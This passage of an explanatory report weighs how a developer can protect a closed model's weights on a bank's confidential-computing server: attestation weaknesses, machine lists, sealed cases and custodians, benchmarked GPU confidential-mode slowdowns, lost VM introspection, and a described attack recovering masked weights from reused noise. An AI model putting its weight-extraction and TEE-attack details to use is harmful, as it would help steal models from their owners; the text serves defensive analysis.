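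Researchers have proposed designs with less overhead. In *SecDDR* (2022), each memory module has its own certified key. When the server starts, the CPU and the module agree on a shared key and a counter, which they use to authenticate the traffic between them. An interposer that changed or replayed data would cause an error. The design needs new memory modules, and the developer must also trust the memory maker or whoever certifies the modules. An observer can still see the type of each command and the flow of traffic. SecDDR would help against attacks that alter data, but authentication alone would not stop someone from reading a deterministic ciphertext.

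Software can provide a partial remedy today. Goodin reports that the TEE.fail researchers suggest adding a 64-bit counter, starting from a random number, to every 64 bits of data before the CPU encrypts it, so that no block repeats. This doubles the data's size, so the 400-gigabyte model would need 800 gigabytes of CPU memory, while the 32-byte data key would need only 64 bytes. A developer could reasonably protect only its keys this way.

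The developer would have to change every program that handles those keys, including the encryption library, but couldn't change Intel's own provisioning software. The forged-report attack would therefore remain possible until Intel fixed that software.

### Lists of approved machines

Every Intel attestation contains an identifier for the processor, so a developer can refuse requests from any machine that isn't on its list of approved machines. If a thief extracted the key from another server, such as one bought secondhand, and used it to forge a report, the report would carry that server's identifier and the developer would refuse it.

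The bank's administrator would extract the key from the listed server and use it to forge reports with the right identifier. The developer could not distinguish these from genuine reports. The list therefore protects against outsiders but not against the bank, which is the party the developer was worried about.

Meta told Goodin that it uses SEV-SNP for WhatsApp with extra protections that would stop TEE.fail attackers from impersonating its servers. It did not dispute that the attack could extract secrets from the AMD hardware. Stopping impersonation may be enough for Meta because it chooses who runs its machines.

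Blockchain networks responded to the attacks mainly by using lists of approved participants. Secret Network stopped admitting new machines and kept only those it knew. The Ritual essay found that every network that published a response either already restricted who could join or began to do so. WireTap had recommended this. These responses are fairly strong evidence that people who had relied on attestation alone, with money at stake, no longer thought it sufficient.

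Intel is working on a more formal version, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an organization signs a statement covering the identifier of a machine it operates. According to the Ritual essay, Intel has published the specification but not the tools, and AMD has announced nothing equivalent. The bank operates its machines itself, so its signature would give the developer no new information. An endorsement from an independent custodian who controlled the server room would be more useful.

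A factory reset could help, however, because under Intel's scheme it gives the machine a new identifier, and endorsements of the old one stop working. The developer's engineer would first lock the server in its case, then reset the processors, and only then register the new identifier. If the bank had extracted a key before the engineer arrived, reports forged with it should carry the old identifier, which is no longer on the list. This procedure is an inference from how the reset works, and a developer should test it before relying on it.

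### Location checks

Flashbots, which builds software for Ethereum, points out that an attestation looks the same whether the machine is in a large cloud data center or a garage. The attestation identifies the processor and the software but not their location. Several projects try to supply evidence of location. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes an assurance that a confidential virtual machine is running in a particular data center. An alliance with the same name has begun more simply, by having people verify that specific machines are under a known provider's control. It also plans cryptographic checks and continuous monitoring, but the Ritual essay reports that neither was in use.

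These checks are only as reliable as the site's security. The Ritual essay describes Google's data centers as having armed guards, biometric locks, constant surveillance and six layers of physical controls. Those measures keep out a stranger with a briefcase, but at the bank the threat comes from people who already work there.

A developer could therefore ask the bank to keep the server in an independent company's data center, where the bank's staff would need an escort. The bank would still have its own machine and network, but they would no longer be in its building. This might satisfy a bank that cares mostly about controlling its records, but not a government that requires everything to stay on its premises.

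### Sealed cases, two-person access and cameras

If the server stays in the bank's building, the remaining defence is to make the attack slow, easy to notice or impossible without help from someone outside the bank. The experiments on memory did not include guards or locks, so how well each measure would work has to be inferred from how the attacks proceed.

A sealed case around the whole server is the most direct measure. A simple seal shows afterwards that someone has opened the case, which can serve as evidence in court but can't undo a theft of the weights. A case with sensors can also respond, for example by cutting the power when someone opens it. This erases the weights and temporary keys from memory, but not the provisioning secrets, which a processor needs to keep across restarts. After any unexplained opening, the developer should therefore not trust the server's attestations until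 an engineer has reset the server and registered it again.

The case also has to let out the heat of eight GPUs and let technicians replace failed parts. The bank can't wait weeks for an engineer each time a memory module or power supply breaks. Every legitimate repair gives a technician the chance to carry out an attack that takes 15 minutes or less.

Two-person access to the servers works only if the two people answer to different organizations. If a bank hosts the servers, two of its employees can watch each other for signs of bribery, but the bank's management could instruct both of them to help it take the weights. One of the two should therefore work for the developer or an independent custodian. That person should know what a server's memory slots are supposed to look like and watch closely enough to notice a change.

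Governments are harder to guard against. Goodin notes that an agency with a valid subpoena could order an organization to carry out such an attack inside its own network. If the host is a government, it may also have legal power over a local custodian. The developer would then need a representative whom that government can't easily compel, and the government could still keep that person out of the server room.

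Cameras have the same weakness if the recordings go to the bank. The developer or custodian needs its own camera, pointed only at the case so that it doesn't film the bank's screens, and an alarm that goes off if the picture stops. The live picture can't leave an air-gapped facility, so someone would have to carry out recordings or watch from a room inside. If the custodian reviews the recordings once a month, it could learn of a theft up to a month late, and copies of the weights may have spread by then.

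A restart may provide an earlier warning, because staff normally have to switch off a server before they can remove a memory module. The developer could treat every unplanned restart as a possible intrusion and release the data key only after someone has inspected the case. This would make it much harder to attack the virtual machine while it loads the model, but it would also keep the model offline after every real power failure until the inspection is done.

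A thief also risks being found out. The Ritual essay calls an interposer attack "loud" because someone has to get the equipment, bring it past the guards, install it and retrieve the data, and several people may learn of it. The essay quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, as saying that a cloud company would not steal from its customers because "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business". She also thinks it is a bad idea to use confidential computing to avoid trusting the host at all.

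Her argument applies less well to the bank. Its guards work for the people who would order the theft, a single administrator could carry out most of it, and its business doesn't depend on a reputation for protecting AI models. The bank could still lose its license, and the developer could enforce their contract. These risks may well deter the bank's management, but they would do less to stop an employee who plans to sell the weights and leave the country.

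## The cost in speed and in the host's oversight of its own machines

Guards, sealed cases and inspections make it more expensive to run a closed model at the bank. Confidential mode slows the model by an amount that depends heavily on the software, and it stops the bank's security staff from looking inside a machine on their own network.

### How much speed the bank loses

Asad and Grunseid measured the slowdown on their server with eight B200 GPUs. They ran each test twice on the same machine, with the same disks, model files and GPUs. The only difference was that one run had both the GPU's confidential mode and the CPU's protection of the virtual machine turned on, and the other had neither. The difference in throughput, the number of tokens (words or parts of words) processed per second, is therefore the slowdown from both protections together.

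They also restarted the machine before each run. An early test without a restart showed a 16 percent loss on a workload that really loses 2 percent, because previous programs had left the GPU in a bad state.

| Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| One GPU, patched software | under 1% of throughput |
| 229-billion-weight model on four GPUs | about 1.5% |
| Same model on eight GPUs | about 3% |
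| Same model on eight GPUs, short answers | about 14% |
| Training on eight GPUs | about 10 to 13% |
| One GPU, unpatched software | about 35 to 39% |

The lowest figures come from favorable conditions. When Asad and Grunseid varied the length of prompts and answers on one patched GPU, the median loss was 1.2 percent and the worst was 6.5 percent. The 1.5 and 3 percent figures are for answers of 2,048 tokens, and the 14 percent figure is for answers of 256. A bank that uses the model to write long reports would therefore lose less speed than one that uses it to sort transactions into categories.

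A 3 percent loss on eight GPUs equals about a quarter of one GPU's output. At 39 percent, the bank would lose the output of about three GPUs.

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, so they have a commercial reason to report small losses. But they also published the unflattering results, and another team with the same hardware could repeat their paired tests.

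### Where the time goes

Confidential mode has almost no effect on the GPU's arithmetic. The delays arise when the GPU communicates with the CPU or with other GPUs.

A model writes its answer one token at a time, and each step requires many commands from the CPU. Sending a command takes 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, because the command channel is encrypted. One such delay is harmless, but vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, sends about 185 commands per step:

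185 × (15.7 − 3.45) microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds

In a test of vLLM with a small model, each step took 4.51 milliseconds normally and 6.79 in confidential mode, which matches that estimate. Steps took 50 percent longer, so throughput fell by a third. Published overheads can differ just depending on whether they are based on time per step or throughput. With more users at once, each step takes longer but the added delay stays the same, so it makes up a smaller share of the step time.

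The usual remedy is a CUDA graph, which records the commands for a step and submits them together. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.4 times as long when the CPU sent the commands separately, but only 4 percent longer when a graph covered the whole step.

The 39 percent loss came mainly from waiting for copies. After each step, the serving software copies the new tokens back to the CPU. On an ordinary GPU, it can prepare and start the next step during the copy. In confidential mode, the copy blocks the program, so the GPU sits idle. A patch moves the waiting to a separate thread so the main program can continue. The standard versions of the serving programs that Asad and Grunseid tested did not yet include this patch, so a customer who installed one could get the 39 percent loss.

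Encrypting NVLink also slows models that run on several GPUs. When the GPUs share the work within each layer, they have to combine their results repeatedly, and encryption reduces the speed of these exchanges by 10 to 18 percent. The slowdown is greater for small messages, whose delay rises from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

Most of this slowdown comes from reading the prompt, which moves large blocks of data between GPUs, so the slowdown per token is smaller when the answer is long. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the slowdown for the 229-billion-weight model and still delivered 94 percent of the throughput. Software can't remove the encryption, but a developer can avoid splitting a model across more GPUs than it needs.

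The bank's 400-gigabyte model resembles another model in the benchmark, which has 397 billion weights. Asad and Grunseid ran that model on eight GPUs in an arrangement that avoids much of the NVLink traffic. With 256-token answers, the speed loss was 11 percent for prompts of about 4,000 tokens and 2 percent for prompts of about 32,000.

### NVIDIA's 98 percent and other tests

NVIDIA tested the same 397-billion-weight model on B300s, a faster version of the B200. It claims 98 percent of normal performance in its article's subtitle, but "up to 98%" in the text. Its table shows throughput losses of 1.0 to 7.5 percent across 14 combinations of load and prompt length, with an average loss of 3.9 percent. Only two of the 14 results reach 98 percent of normal throughput. NVIDIA says it also measured the wait for the first token, but it doesn't include those results in the table.

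Results were less favorable in *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), a paper from Phala Network, the company behind dstack. Models on a B300 lost 13 to 27 percent of their throughput with vLLM's default settings. The loss was 1 percent when requests arrived slowly enough to leave the connection mostly idle. Changing one scheduling setting recovered 57 percent of the lost throughput for one model. Most of the figures come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

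Yin and Wang also disagree with Asad and Grunseid about what causes the slowdowns. Yin and Wang traced nearly all of one slowdown to 1,138 small copies from the CPU to the GPU, each taking 44 times as long as normal, and ruled out delays in launching commands. NVIDIA says those delays are often the larger factor. The teams tested different models under different loads, so both causes may be real. Both teams recommend fewer, larger exchanges with the GPU.

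Phala sells confidential computing too, so neither detailed Blackwell study is independent of the industry. Tests by groups that don't sell it mostly cover the older H100. *Confidential LLM Inference*, from ETH Zurich, found throughput losses of 4 to 8 percent on that GPU, and the losses shrank as batches and inputs grew.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, reported larger losses. The team at Anonym, part of Mozilla, rented an H100 from Google's cloud and found that average response times rose by 21 to 27 percent. Throughput fell by 15.0 and 17.5 percent. The paper gives these gaps as 17.7 and 21.1 percent because it divides by the lower, confidential throughput instead of normal throughput. The larger of their two models also reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests. They advise reserving 15 to 25 percent extra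 capacity as a starting point.

The earlier reputation for almost no slowdown comes partly from *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), in which Zhu, Yin and colleagues found an average performance loss below 9 percent, and almost none for a model with 70 billion weights on an H100. But that model produced only 2.5 tokens per second in their single-user test, or one every 0.4 seconds, so an extra few milliseconds would hardly show.

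The same delays take up a larger share of the running time on a faster GPU. Yin and Wang found that a setup that lost about 10 percent of its speed on an RTX PRO 6000 lost about 26 percent on a B300. Results from Hopper can therefore understate the loss on Blackwell. The bank should ask for a paired test with its own prompts before it agrees on how many GPUs to buy.

### Loading 400 gigabytes

Every weight has to cross the encrypted link when the model starts. Asad and Grunseid measured a transfer rate of about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU. If the developer spreads the model evenly over the bank's eight GPUs, each one receives 50 gigabytes. Loading takes about 5 seconds if all eight load at once, or about 40 seconds if they load one after another.

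Elsewhere in the paper, Asad and Grunseid give a speed of 3.5 gigabytes per second in confidential mode, compared with 51.6 outside it. At those speeds, loading all eight GPUs at once would take about 14 seconds instead of 1. Reading and decrypting the file on the disk takes additional time.

Poor software can slow loading much more than the link does. In Yin and Wang's tests in confidential mode, vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds to load a 63-gigabyte model, and a loader they had designed for that mode took 8.4 seconds. They don't give a time for the default loader with the mode off, so it is unclear how much of the 287 seconds the mode caused. At the default loader's rate, 400 gigabytes would take half an hour, still much less than the days that offline key release can add to a restart.

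### Tools that stop working

Engineers normally find a slow step with a profiler, a program that records what the GPU is doing at each moment. In confidential mode, NVIDIA's profiler stops tracing work on the GPU because its records could reveal protected data. The mode also switches off the performance counters.

The GPU's usual event timers become unreliable for the same reason and can report negative durations. Bad timings affect engineers' work and can also slow the model, because some serving software times several versions of a calculation at start-up and keeps the one that appears fastest. NVIDIA replaces the event timers with a clock inside the GPU that still works, as do Asad and Grunseid.

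Confidential computing mode also blocks NVSwitch multicast, which lets a GPU send the same data to several others in one operation, so programs that use it need a slower alternative. Direct transfers between GPU memory and a network card stop working too, which makes it harder to spread a model over several servers but doesn't affect a model on one server.

The developer can still profile the model on its own premises with confidential mode off. NVIDIA's developer-tools setting restores some of the missing information, but the GPU then fails attestation. If a fault appears only at the bank, engineers have to diagnose it from the virtual machine's CPU activity and the model's overall speed.

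### A virtual machine the bank can't inspect

The bank's security team loses a more important tool.

On ordinary servers, the host can look for malware from outside a virtual machine. The hypervisor reads the machine's memory and checks for signs such as hidden programs, a practice called virtual machine introspection. *Pouring Cloud Virtualization Security Inside Out* (2014) describes how one protected scanner could do this for every virtual machine on a server, and how investigators could use the same method to reconstruct a break-in. *Virtualization Technologies and Cloud Security* (2018) says introspection can also help detect backdoors installed by trusted software, which a bank might fear from a supplier.

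An administrator who can scan the memory for malware can also copy the weights from it. Confidential mode can't block the copying without also blocking the scan, because both require the hypervisor to read the memory.

The host's lack of oversight can also hurt the developer. Qu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *RealmEye* that an attacker who breaks into a confidential virtual machine over the network can install a rootkit, software that hides its own presence, and send out the weights. The host can't see the intruder because it is locked out of the virtual machine.

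Their system restores inspection of confidential virtual machines on Arm processors. It puts the scanner in a small trusted layer that manages the virtual machines. Neither the hypervisor nor the software inside a virtual machine can alter this layer. The scanner can choose when to run, so a dishonest host can't warn the rootkit in advance. In a simulator, it detected a real rootkit that was hiding a program and altering the operating system. An earlier design, 00SEVen, does something similar on AMD processors. Both depend on features specific to those processors, so neither would run on the bank's Intel server.

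Both designs also send their results to the virtual machine's owner, here the developer, so the bank would see only ciphertext. A version for the bank could return a signed verdict, such as "no hidden programs found", without revealing the memory it checked. The two companies would have to agree in advance on which checks the bank could request, because a bank that could request any piece of memory could obtain the data key.

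### Ways to satisfy both sides

Before a sensitive system goes live, someone at the bank or government normally has to approve it, a step often called accreditation. The approver's best basis for trusting a sealed virtual machine is probably an examination of its software before it is sealed.

With a reproducible image, the bank could read the source code, scan the finished image for malware and use its own verifier to check that the server started that image. A developer that won't show its code to a customer could have an independent laboratory review it. Some model file formats can contain programs as well as numbers, so the reviewed software should accept only formats that can't.

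Review also delays fixes. If the laboratory takes two weeks to review each new image, a known flaw stays unpatched for two weeks, unless the contract allows emergency updates to be reviewed afterwards. A reviewed image can also still have a flaw that an attacker exploits while it is running.

The virtual machine could help with that by sending the bank a log of every program it starts, every network connection and every failed request. It would sign each entry with a key tied to its attestation and include a hash of the previous entry, so that the bank could detect a missing entry. An intruder who took over the operating system could write false entries from then on, but couldn't change those the bank already had.

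The developer has reason to restrict these logs, because a single error message could hold the data key. Fixed fields and numeric codes are safer than free text. A compromised program could still hide a secret in the choice or timing of entries, so the developer may also want to limit how many entries the program sends.

Incident response is harder to share. Investigators often want a copy of the machine's memory, but here that copy could contain the data key and the customers' records. Switching the server off stops an attack but destroys the evidence in memory. The companies could agree beforehand that the virtual machine will encrypt any memory copy so that only the two companies together, or an independent investigator, can open it. This feature could also be used to extract the weights, so it would need the same joint control as a change to the key policy.

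The bank still controls everything outside the virtual machine. It can block every network connection except those from its own applications, record prompts and answers, and shut the machine down. If the bank is mainly worried about its data reaching the developer, blocking connections may reassure it more than scanning memory would. These measures don't show that the model's answers are sound, and neither would access to the weights, because nobody can reliably find a hidden behavior by reading billions of numbers.

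None of this guarantees accreditation. The bank should get its regulator's view before buying the server, because a rule requiring the bank's own scanner inside every machine would conflict with the developer's sealed image.

The developer should also worry about the bank's control over the NVLink routes between the GPUs on a B300 server. According to Yin and Wang, the host runs the software that sets up these routes, and the developer can't yet verify that software or its settings through attestation.

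### Masking the weights on ordinary GPUs

Some hosts have only older GPUs without a confidential mode. For them, researchers have proposed keeping the secrets in a CPU's TEE and doing the heavy arithmetic on an ordinary GPU with disguised weights.

In one design, TransLinkGuard, the developer shuffles the rows and columns of the weights in a secret order, and the GPU holds the shuffled weights, which are useless without that order. The TEE has to arrange the data to match. A GPU owner who could see this happening could work out the order, so the TEE first adds random noise to the data. The GPU multiplies the noisy data by the shuffled weights, and the TEE subtracts the noise's effect from the result.

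To know the noise's effect, the TEE has to multiply the noise by the same weights, which is the work this method is meant to spare it. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) tested LLaMA-3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. The first token took 187 seconds with fresh noise, compared with 3.61 seconds when the TEE used a shortcut.

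The shortcut is to prepare a few noise patterns and their effects in advance, then mix them in random proportions for each request. Suppose there are two patterns, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Mixing *a* parts of the first with *b* parts of the second gives the noise (*a*, *b*, *a* + *b*), in which the third number is always the sum of the first two. Anyone who notices this can subtract the first two numbers of the noisy data from the third, which cancels the noise and leaves a value that depends only on the secret data.

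The tested system mixed ten patterns, each with 14,336 numbers, so the noise left far more relationships like this one. Saini and colleagues used them to filter out the noise and recover the secret order. This took about 6.2 minutes for one layer of LLaMA-3 8B, or a little over three hours for all 32 layers at that rate. One layer of a 405-billion-weight model took about 101 minutes. The recovered small model was as accurate as the original and ran at full speed without the TEE.

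Adding more noise patterns delays the attack in proportion to their number but doesn't prevent it. Fresh noise for every request would stop the attack, but with a 37- to 55-fold slowdown. The attack was tested only against a simulation of the protocol. The speed tests used a single CPU thread, so a large server might reduce the slowdown. Even the insecure shortcut of reusing noise produced only 18 tokens per second, compared with 240 on an unprotected GPU.

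For a host without confidential GPUs, masking is therefore a poor substitute. A smaller model could run entirely inside a CPU's TEE instead. *Confidential LLM Inference* tested this with models of up to 70 billion weights and found that CPUs can sometimes be more cost-effective than confidential GPUs. The bank's 400-gigabyte model is much larger than any it tested.
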